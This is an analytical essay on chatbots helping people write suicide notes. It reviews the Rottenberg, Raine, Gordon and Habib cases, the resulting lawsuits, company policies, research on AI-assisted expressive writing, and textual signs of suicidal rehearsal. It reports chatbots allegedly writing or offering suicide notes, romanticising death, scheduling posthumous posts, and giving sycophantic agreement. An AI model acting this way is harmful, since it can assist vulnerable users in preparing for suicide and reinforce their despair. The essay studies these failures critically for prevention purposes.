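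These scales count the letter as a sign of danger, but that does not mean that writing it increases the danger. A person may write one because they have already decided to die, in which case the letter reflects the risk without adding to it. The letter is also an imperfect sign, since most people who die by suicide do not leave one, and it does not indicate how much time is left. *The Psychological Pathway to Suicide Attempts* notes that as little as ten minutes can pass between considering suicide and attempting it, and that a person's risk can change within hours.

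There are reasons to think that writing the letter adds to the risk. The writer has to imagine being dead and somebody else reading the words. Ten of Holmes's 15 participants had pictured what might happen if they died, while only four remembered verbal thoughts about it, so thinking about their own death seems to call up images easily. *Treatment of Intrusive Suicidal Imagery Using Eye Movements* suggests that suicidal people may develop a narrative about suicide, a form of rumination, between having suicidal thoughts and acting on them. Writing a letter could give that narrative a fixed form. Finishing the letter also completes a task that the person may want to get done before they die.

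There are also reasons to doubt it. A letter consists of words, and De Rozario's study linked past attempts to images but not to verbal thoughts. Schmaal's participants, however, rated their verbal thoughts as about as real, compelling and distressing as their images. Writing to someone they love might also remind a person of a reason to live, as thinking of their cats did for one of Nilsson's participants. But concern for others doesn't always protect people. Another participant thought carefully about how to spare their family and harmed themselves anyway.

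None of these studies asked anyone to write a goodbye letter or compared people who had written one with similar people who had not. The case that writing the letter acts as rehearsal therefore rests on an analogy with mental images of suicide, and the evidence about those images is mostly correlational. The case that the letter is a warning sign is stronger. If it is only a warning sign, a helper who refuses to write it leaves the person in as much danger as before, and what the helper does next matters more than the refusal.

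## Cases in which chatbots helped write suicide notes, and the rules companies set

In one well-documented case, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, helped a woman with the goodbye letter she left for her parents. A family suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave their son similar help. These cases show that people ask chatbots for help with such letters, and that a chatbot can urge someone to get help and still assist with the letter. They can't show whether the assistance made a death more likely.

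AI companies forbid assistance with suicide but generally allow people to write about it. A goodbye letter falls between the two, and the rules' broad wording leaves much of the decision to the model.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had used ChatGPT for recipes, cover letters and fitness plans, and in autumn 2024 she told it to act as a therapist called Harry. Her parents learned of this only in July 2025, when her best friend looked through her laptop. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about it in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), a New York Times essay, and later gave the chat log of nearly 1,800 pages to the US public broadcaster NPR.

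Much of what the chatbot wrote was sensible. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* reports that when Rottenberg mentioned suicidal thoughts, it advised her to see a therapist, make a safety plan and call 988, the US crisis line. In early November she wrote that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving but didn't want to, because of what it would do to her family. The chatbot urged her to contact someone at once. She was already seeing a therapist, but she told the chatbot that she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from everyone. In December she told her parents about the thoughts, but assured them they didn't need to worry.

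When Rottenberg first asked the chatbot to write her goodbye letter, it refused. NPR reports that it later wrote the one she left for her parents. Reiley's essay instead describes a request to improve a note. In The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025), Reiley said that her daughter had gathered her own thoughts, which sounded much more like her, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them so that they would hurt her parents less. In RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*, Reiley said only that the chatbot had helped. These accounts could all be true if Rottenberg supplied the thoughts and the chatbot composed the finished text.

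It matters whether Rottenberg or the chatbot composed the letter. If the chatbot mostly edited, she had already imagined her parents reading it and decided what to tell them, so she had done the part most like rehearsal by herself, and the chatbot helped her finish. A rule that stopped chatbots from drafting goodbye letters but let them edit a draft would not have prevented that help.

Reiley's daughter wanted the letter to spare her parents pain, but Reiley wrote that not even the best-written letter in the English language could have done so. She and her husband "hated the note", which seemed flat to them and didn't sound like their daughter. Because the chatbot had helped write it, they were left without last words that were her own.

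The letter may also have affected Rottenberg. In November, she gave her family's pain as her reason for not wanting to die. The letter was meant to reduce that pain, so help with writing it could have made the pain seem more manageable and weakened her reason. This is speculation, and Reiley doesn't claim it.

Reiley's main complaint is that the chatbot made it easier for her daughter to hide her distress. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused the death, but thinks that without it, more of her daughter's distress would have reached people who could help. In an interview with Hepburn, *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*, she called the chatbot a "release valve" that let her daughter keep her secret. If disclosure brings relief, as Pennebaker first proposed, that relief could still be dangerous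 because it might remove the pressure to tell another person.

Another piece of writing misled her parents more directly. In early 2025, they asked her to list what she would do for herself each day. They took her thoughtful list as a sign that she was thinking clearly, but later discovered from the log that ChatGPT had generated it.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, as reported by 404 Media, he first used ChatGPT for homework and to explore his interests, then told it that his dog and grandmother had died and that he felt no emotion. The family alleges that the chatbot had harmful conversations with him for months, discouraged him from reaching out to family and friends, and helped him write his suicide note, as Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who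 claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*.

Accounts of the allegation about the suicide note vary. An article on the website of Edelson, the law firm representing the parents, says that the chatbot offered to write the note. Offering would arguably be worse than agreeing to help, because the chatbot would have suggested a step in preparing for suicide instead of responding to a request for help with one.

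Responding in court in November 2025, OpenAI called Raine's death a tragedy but said a full reading of his conversations showed that ChatGPT had not caused it (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. It also attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, as quoted by Futurism.

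Parts of this defence are stronger than others. If Raine had been suicidal for years, that is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot was the sole cause, though it could still have made things worse. The 100 referrals don't disprove the allegation about the note, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line and help with a letter in the same conversation, as one did in the Rottenberg log. Whatever "unforeseeable" means in law, people outside the company had foreseen that suicidal users would confide in chatbots, including Pennebaker, who raised the problem in his 2023 essay.

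Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), testified to the US Senate that OpenAI's systems flag messages about suicide internally, yet the company calls neither parents nor the authorities. By his account, the company had a warning sign that the family lacked, so he objects to its inaction as well as to what the chatbot wrote.

### Austin Gordon and a rewritten children's book

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in the autumn of 2025. His case involves a literary text as well as a letter. Cole's *Tell Everyone* (2026) describes how Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mainly to write silly stories and inside jokes with his partner, Megan Jones. By late 2024 he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other. After he and Jones broke up for the last time in 2025, he told ChatGPT he was still in love with her. It replied that trying to get back together was a bad idea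 for the moment, and that he could keep talking to it whatever he did.

His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT described the end of existence as peaceful and turned his favourite childhood picture book into what the complaint calls a "suicide lullaby", according to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*. The complaint says police found his body, with a copy of the book, three days after that exchange ended. According to Courthouse News, it also says he was in therapy and taking medication when the conversations began to deteriorate. OpenAI called the death "a very tragic situation" and said it was reviewing the filings.

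If the allegation is accurate, the rewritten book would be hard to recognise from its form as preparation for suicide. It is not addressed to anyone and contains no arrangements, and Gordon had been writing playful stories with the chatbot for years. It is more worrying that the book allegedly made death seem soothing. A bedtime story is meant to comfort, and the people Carey and colleagues interviewed regarded comforting images of suicide as more dangerous than distressing ones.

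Gordon also left a letter for Jones. CBS News reports the allegation about the book but no allegation that a chatbot helped with the letter. Many people write letters to a former partner that they never send, but Gordon's was a goodbye letter, so it is hard to tell a letter's purpose from its recipient.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The California cases are now part of one proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 2026) grouped 12 suits against OpenAI, including those of the Raine and Gordon families. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

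A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, families can win by proving that a defect caused the harm, without proving that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside that law. The families reply that OpenAI chose to design ChatGPT for emotional intimacy at the expense of safety, which they call a defect. The answer will affect how easily the families can win, but it won't show whether help with a suicide note makes suicide more likely.

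In one of the newer lawsuits, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, alleges that in April 2026 he told ChatGPT he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and that the chatbot complied. Scheduling the posts is an arrangement for after death, much like leaving a letter, though this allegation does not involve writing them.

According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did in June. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. As examples of harm, they allege that ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it.

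### What the conversations have in common

Rottenberg, Raine and Gordon all used ChatGPT for months or years, starting with harmless requests and later confiding in it. By the end, according to the log or the lawsuits, the chatbot was writing or helping with a text connected to each person's death. There was no obvious moment when venting turned into making arrangements, and the earlier conversations would have made the later requests look like a continuation.

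The change can also be quick. According to the Habib complaint, his suicidal thoughts first appeared in the conversations in late March, and the request about the posts followed on 22 April, less than four weeks later. A safeguard designed to detect months of decline might not have reacted in time.

Chatbots in these cases also often gave supportive replies. The chatbot told Rottenberg that she was brave to share her suicidal thoughts. This angered Reiley, who pointed out that her daughter was telling a machine because she couldn't tell a person. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said that the chatbot was responding to Rottenberg's requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they had come that day and what had happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg didn't want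 to tell her therapist.

This explains how the advice could be reasonable and the outcome still bad. Someone who graded the chatbot's replies one at a time might approve of most of them. They would see the failure only by reading the November offer of a crisis line alongside the letter that came later.

But these patterns are much easier to see in hindsight. Many people start by asking a chatbot for recipes and later discuss their troubles with it, and some write sad poems or letters. The same sequence would look unremarkable in the log of someone who recovered.

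### What the companies' rules say

Companies publish usage policies, which restrict what people may do with a model, and other documents that describe how the model should behave. A usage policy may help a company in court, but it is unlikely to stop a person in crisis. OpenAI relied on its usage policies in the Raine case. According to Gizmodo, the company said in its filing that users may not use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypass its safety measures, and that Raine needed a parent's permission to use it.

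OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they must not encourage or enable self-harm and should respond to distress with empathy and, where appropriate, sources of support. In September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing.

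In a usage policy dated September 2025, Anthropic forbids people to use its chatbot Claude to facilitate, promote or glamorise suicide or self-harm. Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, leaves more to judgement. Under it, Claude should weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone will use the information to do harm. Users discussing personal struggles can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of risk. If a life is in danger, Claude should always point the person to emergency services or basic safety information.

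Google's December 2024 policy for its generative AI products bans content that facilitates self-harm but allows exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds. Under its guidelines for the Gemini chatbot, Gemini should not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. All three companies revise these documents often, so the wording may have changed since.

These rules don't forbid helping an adult with a diary entry about despair or a poem about having once wanted to die. They clearly forbid encouraging suicide or giving instructions for it. Whether they forbid help with a goodbye letter depends on what counts as "enabling" or "facilitating" suicide. A narrow reading of those terms excludes such help because a letter gives nobody the means to die, but a broader reading includes it because writing the letter can be part of preparing for suicide. The broader reading seems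 right when the person has said that they intend to use the letter.

Reiley wants a rule that chatbots refuse to help with suicide notes. She told RNZ that such help "clearly could be programmed out". The rule would be easy to apply to an explicit request, but it would do little about a text like Gordon's rewritten book. Refusing would not be enough even for an obvious goodbye letter, because when the chatbot at first refused Rottenberg, she was still alone with the same intention.

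OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT handles such requests. A spokesperson told NPR in 2026 that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, including indirect ones that emerge over time, refuse requests for harmful information, and direct people to crisis lines or someone they trust. Experts who spoke to Chatterjee thought general-purpose chatbots had become much safer in the year or so since Rottenberg's death.

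In May 2026 OpenAI also introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets users name someone for the company to alert in a crisis. That person has to agree in advance. If ChatGPT detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it encourages the user to contact that person, and a small team at OpenAI reviews the situation. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short notice that self-harm came up, without sharing any of the conversation.

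This partly answers Matthew Raine's complaint that OpenAI kept warnings to itself. But people have to choose to use it, and those hiding suicidal thoughts have the least reason to. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called it a small step in the right direction, but she would prefer a trained crisis counsellor to join the conversation. She also warned that a user could be hurt if the person they chose declined. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures.

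### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

OpenAI reported in the autumn of 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations in a given week with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR applied that share to 900 million weekly users, a figure it attributes to ChatGPT, and got about 1.35 million people a week. The true number could be higher or lower, because the share may have changed since 2025 and depends on how well OpenAI's systems recognise such conversations. The share also doesn't show how many of these people asked for help with a suicide note.

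According to Matthew Raine's testimony, Altman also estimated that 1,500 people a week could be talking to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. This seems to be a rough calculation, not a count of known deaths. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly 14,000 a week. The Times put ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 at about 8% of the world's population. If people who die by suicide used ChatGPT at the same rate, about 1,100 of them each week would be users. Altman's estimate is not far from what ChatGPT's popularity alone would produce, so it is not evidence that the chatbot raises or lowers the risk of suicide.

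The two figures show that signs of planning are rarely followed by death within the week. Even if all 1,500 people were among the 1.35 million, they would make up about one in 900. That is still a terrible number of deaths, but a chatbot that assumed everyone showing these signs was about to die would nearly always be wrong.

### What case records leave out

The known cases can't show what share of this writing ends badly, because people sue after a death. If a thousand people asked a chatbot for help with a despairing letter and felt better for it, their conversations would probably never reach a court or a newspaper. The known cases can't show the total number of bad outcomes either, because some families may never look for chatbot conversations. Rottenberg's family had searched her journals and voice memos for months before her friend thought to check ChatGPT.

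The records also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Reiley believes Rottenberg might have told her therapist, but Rottenberg might also have written the letter alone and told nobody. She hid how ill she was even though her parents were attentive and one of them is a psychologist who studies depression. Raine might have confided in a friend, or in no one.

Another weakness of lawsuits as evidence is that each side chooses which messages to quote. The Raine family's lawyers cite the harmful replies, and OpenAI cites the referrals. Rottenberg's log is more useful here because NPR had all of it and her parents are not suing. But its messages are undated, according to The Times, so it is hard to tell how long before her death she asked for the letter. The log also doesn't show how ChatGPT behaved by default, because she had told it to act as a therapist.

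The log has no dates, so it doesn't show whether working on the letter brought Rottenberg closer to suicide or whether she asked for help with it after she had decided. Even exact dates would show only the order of events. To find out whether the help made a difference, researchers would need to compare people who received it with similar people who asked for it but didn't get it.

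## Studies of AI help with personal writing

People often feel a little better after writing with a model's help, but it is usually unclear whether the model caused the improvement. The two most detailed experiments had no group that wrote without AI, and neither included a follow-up after the session. They provide clearer evidence that people felt less ownership of a text when the model had supplied more of the words.

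A model can help someone write by asking questions, reflecting back what they have written, suggesting a new way to interpret it, or writing the text for them. The writer does a different share of the work in each case.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary writing

One trial compared Amanda, a chatbot built on ChatGPT, with a writing task meant to help people resolve a conflict with their partner. According to Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?*, the researchers gave the chatbot to half of 258 people with non-abusive conflicts and the writing task to the other half. Participants in both groups said they had benefited, and the groups' results did not clearly differ.

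With about 129 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, so the trial could have missed a small advantage for either group. It also needed a third group that did neither, because people often calm down after an argument without any help. *AI-Enhanced Versus Clinician-Guided Expressive Writing for Improving Psychological Well-Being in Cancer Survivors* has this design, comparing AI-enhanced expressive writing with clinician-guided digital support and with usual care.

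*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) compared how happy people felt after discussing a topic with a chatbot or writing about it in a journal, and found that the conversations improved well-being. But the journal writers spent only about a minute on each topic, to match the length of the conversations. Expressive writing normally lasts at least 15 minutes and lowers mood at first, so measuring happiness right afterward is a poor test of it.

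Results are mixed on whether the benefit lasts. Stewart et al. (2023) tested Expressive Interviewing, a chatbot that combines expressive writing with motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Participants' mental health improved in the short but not the long term. The researchers still thought the chatbot could serve as a short-term solution for patients without access to ordinary therapy.

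A more recent trial, reported in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), had more encouraging results. It was preregistered and randomised 254 adults in the United States and Britain. The researchers' chatbot, overit, spends a single session helping users reconsider their beliefs about a break-up, and the paper reports a sustained reduction in distress. That is promising, given how badly some separated adults did in Sbarra's trial of expressive writing. But overit has one narrow purpose, so this doesn't show that a general-purpose chatbot would help someone write to a former partner.

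Feeling better also doesn't guarantee that a person will act differently. *Not All Nudges Land* (2026), a study of AI prompts in journaling, concludes that the prompts affect only some behaviours and that people don't always act on their intentions. If a chatbot persuades a distressed user to write that they will ring their sister tomorrow, the user may still not call.

### Asking questions

In *Two Modes of Reflection*, Norihama, Iwane and colleagues (2026) had 47 people in Japan write about the stress of looking after a child, parent or partner. Every day for three weeks, a chatbot picked the moment in the past 24 hours when the person had reported the most stress and asked them to write about it. The caregivers wrote the entries themselves, in about 100 Japanese characters (a few sentences) on average.

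The caregivers' average score on a stress questionnaire fell from 30.5 to 27.1 (d = 0.42). The study had no comparison group, so the fall is weak evidence that the writing helped. The study is more informative about timing. The prompts arrived at random times of day, so caregivers wrote some entries within two hours of the stressful incident and others the next day. Many said that writing soon afterwards let them remember details and release their feelings, whereas waiting made them calmer and more objective. One thought their immediate entries might have been closer to venting than to self-analysis.

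The entries only partly support what the caregivers said. Entries written the next day contained less about the other person's feelings, as one might expect, but their conclusions were also shorter. Waiting did not reliably increase how much people analysed their own situation. The researchers tested 19 categories of text, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

If the caregivers are right about timing, people who open a chatbot during a crisis will mostly vent. A chatbot could suggest returning to the subject the next day, but that would be bad advice for someone who might not be safe overnight.

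One parent noticed that they were most irritable when looking after their child alone in the evening. They moved the housework to the morning and became less irritable. Of the three accounts of why writing helps, this best fits the idea that people benefit from forming a coherent story, because the parent had worked out a cause. But changing the routine may have helped more than the writing did.

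The gratitude-writing experiment in *Supporting Without Taking Over* randomly assigned 401 participants to one of two AI assistants. Participants spent at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of thanks or a reflection on things they were grateful for. One assistant asked an open question when the writer had stopped typing for 20 seconds, and the other suggested text to continue the writing after a pause of about one second.

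Among those who got questions, 12% said the AI had made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of those who got suggested text. They also claimed a larger share of ownership when they divided it between themselves and the AI, although a separate ownership questionnaire found no difference. Some disliked the questions, including one participant who said that pausing to read a question triggered another, so the interruptions kept building up. Another 16% of the group said the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, so some of them were effectively writing alone.

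### Writing the text

People's balance of positive over negative feelings improved by about 0.8 to 1.6 points, on a scale from −24 to 24, when they were given suggested text, but did not improve when they were given questions. This is some evidence against the idea that people have to find all the words themselves to benefit, at least when the task is pleasant and the benefit is a brief lift in mood.

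However, the writers accepted only 12% to 18% of the suggestions on average, so they probably still wrote most of the text. One writer said they seldom used the suggestions but that reading them kept their thoughts moving. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model writes a whole letter. It also didn't involve a traumatic memory, so it can't test whether writing helps through exposure.

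People who accepted more suggestions rated the experience more highly but felt less ownership of the text (a correlation of −0.43) and less control over it. Accepting more suggestions was not reliably related to changes in well-being. A company would therefore learn little from acceptance rates about whether such a feature was good for its users.

About 27% of people who received suggested text called the AI's output generic, repetitive or off-target, compared with 17% of those who received questions. Some said the suggestions interrupted their train of thought, and a few felt that a letter of thanks had to be in their own words. Sophie Rottenberg's parents had a similar objection to the goodbye letter that ChatGPT helped her write, which suggests that authorship can matter to the reader as well as the writer.

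Negative feelings also rose during the session, whichever assistant people had. The rise may be real, since gratitude can bring up loss or guilt. It may also be partly an artefact of the mood questionnaire, which had more than one set of answer labels that the researchers treated as equivalent. No group wrote unaided, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI contributed. They also left out about a third of the 612 people who began the study, including 89 who submitted no text, some of whom may have found the task upsetting.

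### Reflecting back and suggesting a new reading

Participants' writing in the reframing experiment was closer to the distressing material of expressive writing. For *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people in the summer of 2024 to write about a recent stressful experience, using instructions adapted from Pennebaker's. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rewrote each account in the first person. The researchers had told it to look for distorted thoughts, challenge them and produce a more balanced version, a technique therapists call cognitive reframing. Participants rated their own text and then the new one, which they edited while explaining their reactions.

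| Measure | Scale | Average change | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | −0.61 | 60.7% fell |
| Positive feelings | 1 to 5 | +0.05 | 32.1% rose, 28.6% fell |
| Intensity of emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 | 75.0% fell |
| Text true to current self | 1 to 5 | −1.29 | 67.9% fell |
| Text true to the self they aspire to | 1 to 5 | +0.61 | 53.6% rose |
| Ownership of the text | 1 to 5 | −1.93 | 78.6% fell |

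The AI may not have caused the drop in negative feelings. Participants gave their "before" ratings just after writing about something stressful, when mood tends to be at its lowest, and no comparison group rested for a few minutes instead of reading a new version. The drop in their sense of ownership is easier to attribute to the rewriting, since participants were comparing the model's text with what they had just written.

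Participants reacted differently to the two things the model did. When it restated what they had written, several felt understood. One was struck by its use of the word "often", which captured a feeling that a flat statement would have exaggerated. The same participant said the problem no longer felt stuck inside them. Although that sounds like Pennebaker's theory of releasing inhibition, the participant had already written everything down before the model replied, so feeling understood seems to have added something that disclosure alone had not.

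In a follow-up to their interviews, Yin and Xiao asked eight people who had written unsent messages to try nine versions of a notes app, one of which gave an AI's response. Most welcomed the AI's validation, though several found its replies somewhat generic.

A reply may also make people more guarded. The same eight people wrote more honestly in a version of the app where they were told the message would never be sent. When the app was going to read their words aloud to them, some toned the message down, even though nobody else would hear it. A participant in Yang and colleagues' study said they had poured out their emotions as they would in a journal, and would have written differently to a person or to a bot that addressed them directly.

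Participants were more sharply divided over new interpretations than over restatements. Some found the more optimistic version of themselves motivating. Others found it discouraging, including one who said the positivity made their "dark side seem even darker". Another participant couldn't visit their family because of their visa status. The model wrote that they could find ways to stay connected, which they dismissed as "empty talk" because the problem was outside their control.

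The model also made errors of fact and emphasis. One participant, who had described worrying until the very last moment, felt that the model had reduced this to a happy ending. If writing helps by exposing people to a painful memory, removing the worst parts could remove the benefit. If reading the model's reframed story relieved people's distress, that would also challenge the story account, because they wouldn't need to build a story themselves. But the experiment had no control group, so there is no way to tell from it whether reading the story helped.

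Much of the resentment was about advice written in the first person. Several participants would have accepted the same advice if it had addressed them as "you" instead of speaking for them. One person responded to a list of first-person solutions by asking, "Why are you trying to be me?" Another didn't want to commit, even on paper, to something they weren't sure of. A chatbot that drafts someone's diary entry has the same problem, because diary entries are nearly always in the first person.

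### Whether an agreeable chatbot encourages rumination

Friends who repeatedly discuss the same problem, a habit psychologists call co-rumination, can keep each other upset. An always agreeable chatbot could take the friend's place at any hour, however often the person returned to the problem.

The gratitude, reframing and caregiver studies did not measure rumination. The closest evidence comes from the experiment on venting to a chatbot, in which venting reduced anger and frustration. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that agreement immediately makes people more upset. But PsyPost reports that venting did not make people feel more supported or less lonely. Someone who feels calmer but just as alone has a reason to return to the chatbot and vent again. Rottenberg's mother also worried about relief without company.

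A comment from one of Yang and colleagues' participants suggests how agreement could do harm. The participant said that seeing their thoughts repeated back showed that the thoughts were "not stupid, they are solid". That is reassuring for a student under stress, but a person who believes that their family would be better off without them might take a similar reply as a sign that this belief is solid too. The researchers distinguish this kind of mirroring from agreeing with a user's negative thoughts, but the user may not notice the difference.

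An agreeable chatbot also sees only the writer's side of a conflict. One woman Yin and Xiao interviewed wrote an angry letter to a former partner, convinced that he didn't care about her. When she met him later, she realised that he would have cried if he had read it. A chatbot that saw only the letter couldn't have known this, and an agreeable one might have confirmed her belief that he didn't care.

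People can get stuck without AI. Another interviewee had spent years wondering whether to send a message to a relative, and found it easier to imagine what could go wrong than what they would do if the reply was kind. A chatbot might help end the delay by asking what they would do then, or it might prolong it by helping with one more draft.

Which of these a chatbot does will depend partly on what its makers reward. In the reframing experiment, people were generally more receptive to having their thoughts reflected than changed. If that is typical, training a model to please its users would tend to make it agree with them more and challenge them less. In the gratitude experiment, people who rated the AI's questions as helpful did not have reliably larger gains in well-being, so users' approval isn't a good guide to benefit.

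### Who was left out

These studies can't show that AI help with writing is safe for people at risk of suicide. None of the 28 people in the reframing experiment reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment, and 27 were graduate students. Yang and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to people in severe distress. They also told participants to leave out highly sensitive information, such as specific medical diagnoses, but people confiding in a chatbot may well include such information.

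The caregivers had all volunteered because they were under stress, but Norihama and colleagues planned to end anyone's participation if the stress became excessive. Participants in the gratitude experiment had to meet requirements for age, language and computer access, or be students. None of the requirements concerned mental health, so suicidal people may have taken part. Because the researchers did not measure suicidal thoughts, nobody knows how any such participants fared.

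The results may not carry over to suicidal people. An optimistic rewrite made some stressed students feel inadequate because it described steps they couldn't take. That could be more dangerous for a suicidal person, just as it was dangerous for one of Nilsson's patients to picture a happy home that was out of reach.

Of these studies, the interviews about unsent messages come closest to the case of a goodbye letter. One participant wanted people to know what had happened to them but didn't want to face the reaction, and hoped someone might find the writing if they died. Yin and Xiao were studying why people hold messages back and did not assess suicide risk. The remark may have been only a passing thought, but a person preparing for suicide could give the same reason for leaving a letter.

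## How a model could tell therapeutic writing from rehearsal

A model has to consider the whole conversation, because no single feature of a text reliably separates therapeutic writing from rehearsal of self-harm. The clearest sign of danger is a stated plan or intention, but many people at risk never state one. If the model is still unsure, it has to ask what the writing is for. Chatbots now respond to explicit talk of suicide almost every time, but the main tests did not measure whether they can tell a goodbye letter from a letter the writer will never send.

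### Signs in the text

Researchers have data on several possible signs, but the data seldom compare therapeutic writing with rehearsal.

| Sign | What might suggest rehearsal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in time | The text looks ahead to the writer's death | Data that conflict |
| Addressee | A real person is supposed to read it after the death | Data on suicide notes only |
| Settling affairs, absolving survivors | Instructions, apologies, assurances that nobody is to blame | Data on instructions and apologies, conjecture about absolution |
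| Time or means | The writer mentions either one | The best support, from clinical scales |
| Change across sessions | A plan becomes more definite | Mostly conjecture |
| Causal and insight words | They do not increase | Data on health, none on suicide risk |

Verb tense is a poor guide to whether a text is about a crisis that is over or a death still to come, though the first seems safer. *Learning from various labeling strategies for suicide-related messages on social media* (2017) found that tweets classed as suicidal tended to describe the act as ongoing, while other tweets more often put it in the past. But many of the other tweets were about news, such as the death of Robin Williams. Tense helped to distinguish people writing about themselves from people writing about someone else, which is easier than distinguishing a person's past crisis from a present one.

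*Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* found nearly the opposite. Clinicians asked 305 Chinese speakers about suicide and rated their risk from the answers. With each extra percentage point of past-tense markers, the odds of a higher rating rose by 24%. People without suicidal thoughts may have had less to tell, and only 13 people were at high risk. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who writes in the past tense is safe.

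How long ago the crisis happened probably matters more. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to screen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. They told the screening model not to flag suicidal thoughts that were clearly over, but to be careful if "the past" meant the last few days or weeks.

The addressee isn't decisive either. In *Understanding for Prevention*, a study of forensic reports, a third of the suicide notes named no addressee, about 12% addressed the family or a relative, and 23% addressed another specific person. A missing addressee therefore doesn't rule out a goodbye letter, and a text addressed to a former partner can be an ordinary unsent letter. It would help more to know whether and when the writer wants the person to read it.

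Researchers can agree about the purpose of such acts if they have the person's own account. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, coders read people's descriptions of their preparations and sorted them by purpose, so ten notes counted as one act of communication. The coders agreed closely on how many preparatory actions each person had taken (a correlation of 0.96). A model given only a draft lacks such an account unless the user has volunteered one, so it has good reason to ask what the writing is for.

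Most goodbye letters don't mention practical arrangements, though these are an obvious sign of rehearsal. In the forensic study, 39% of notes contained a farewell, 27% explained the reasons for the suicide, 16% gave instructions or made requests, and 16% apologised or asked for forgiveness. A model that looked mainly for instructions about money or possessions would miss about five in six notes.

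The idea that absolving survivors is a useful sign is conjecture, but it has some logic. Telling parents that they are not to blame for the writer's death presupposes the death, whereas apologising to a former partner presupposes only that something went wrong between them.

A model that treated a warm, loving tone as a sign of safety would be wrong about many suicide notes. *Cognitive networks detect structural patterns and emotional complexity in suicide notes* examined the last sentences of 139 genuine notes and found 75 different positive words and 39 negative ones. Gloomy writing can still be a sign of distress. In a trial by Robertson (2025), *The Effects of Expressive Writing and Benefit-Focused Writing*, students who wrote in a more negative tone had more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

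Mentioning a time or a means is the strongest of the six signs. The Columbia scale ranks a specific plan with intent just below preparatory acts, and Stamatis's team told the screening model to treat a wish to be dead as more serious when a plan or preparations accompanied it. But people can keep a plan to themselves. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations.

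That figure seems to conflict with another of the Ash instructions, under which an explicit denial counts as strong evidence of safety unless the person is planning suicide, behaving inconsistently with the denial or getting rapidly worse. Both can be reasonable, because most people who say they are not suicidal are telling the truth, even though many of those who die by suicide have said the same. A model can give a denial some weight, but much less if the person has also asked for a letter to leave behind.

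### Signs that develop over time

People write many kinds of text before a suicide, sometimes over long periods. *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* cites a description of the diary as "a suicide note with history" and argues that anyone judging a threat should consider the genre and order of a person's earlier messages. One diary entry might look harmless even if the last 20 show someone withdrawing from everyone they know.

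Written exposure therapy depends on returning to the same subject, so repetition alone is not a sign of rehearsal. A plan that gained detail each time would be more worrying, as would a writer who stopped mentioning anything after a certain date. The Ash instructions include a similar pattern, in which someone moves from finding life hard to being unable to cope, then to wanting a way out, then to death. Stamatis and colleagues tested the instructions as a whole, so their results don't show whether this pattern is informative.

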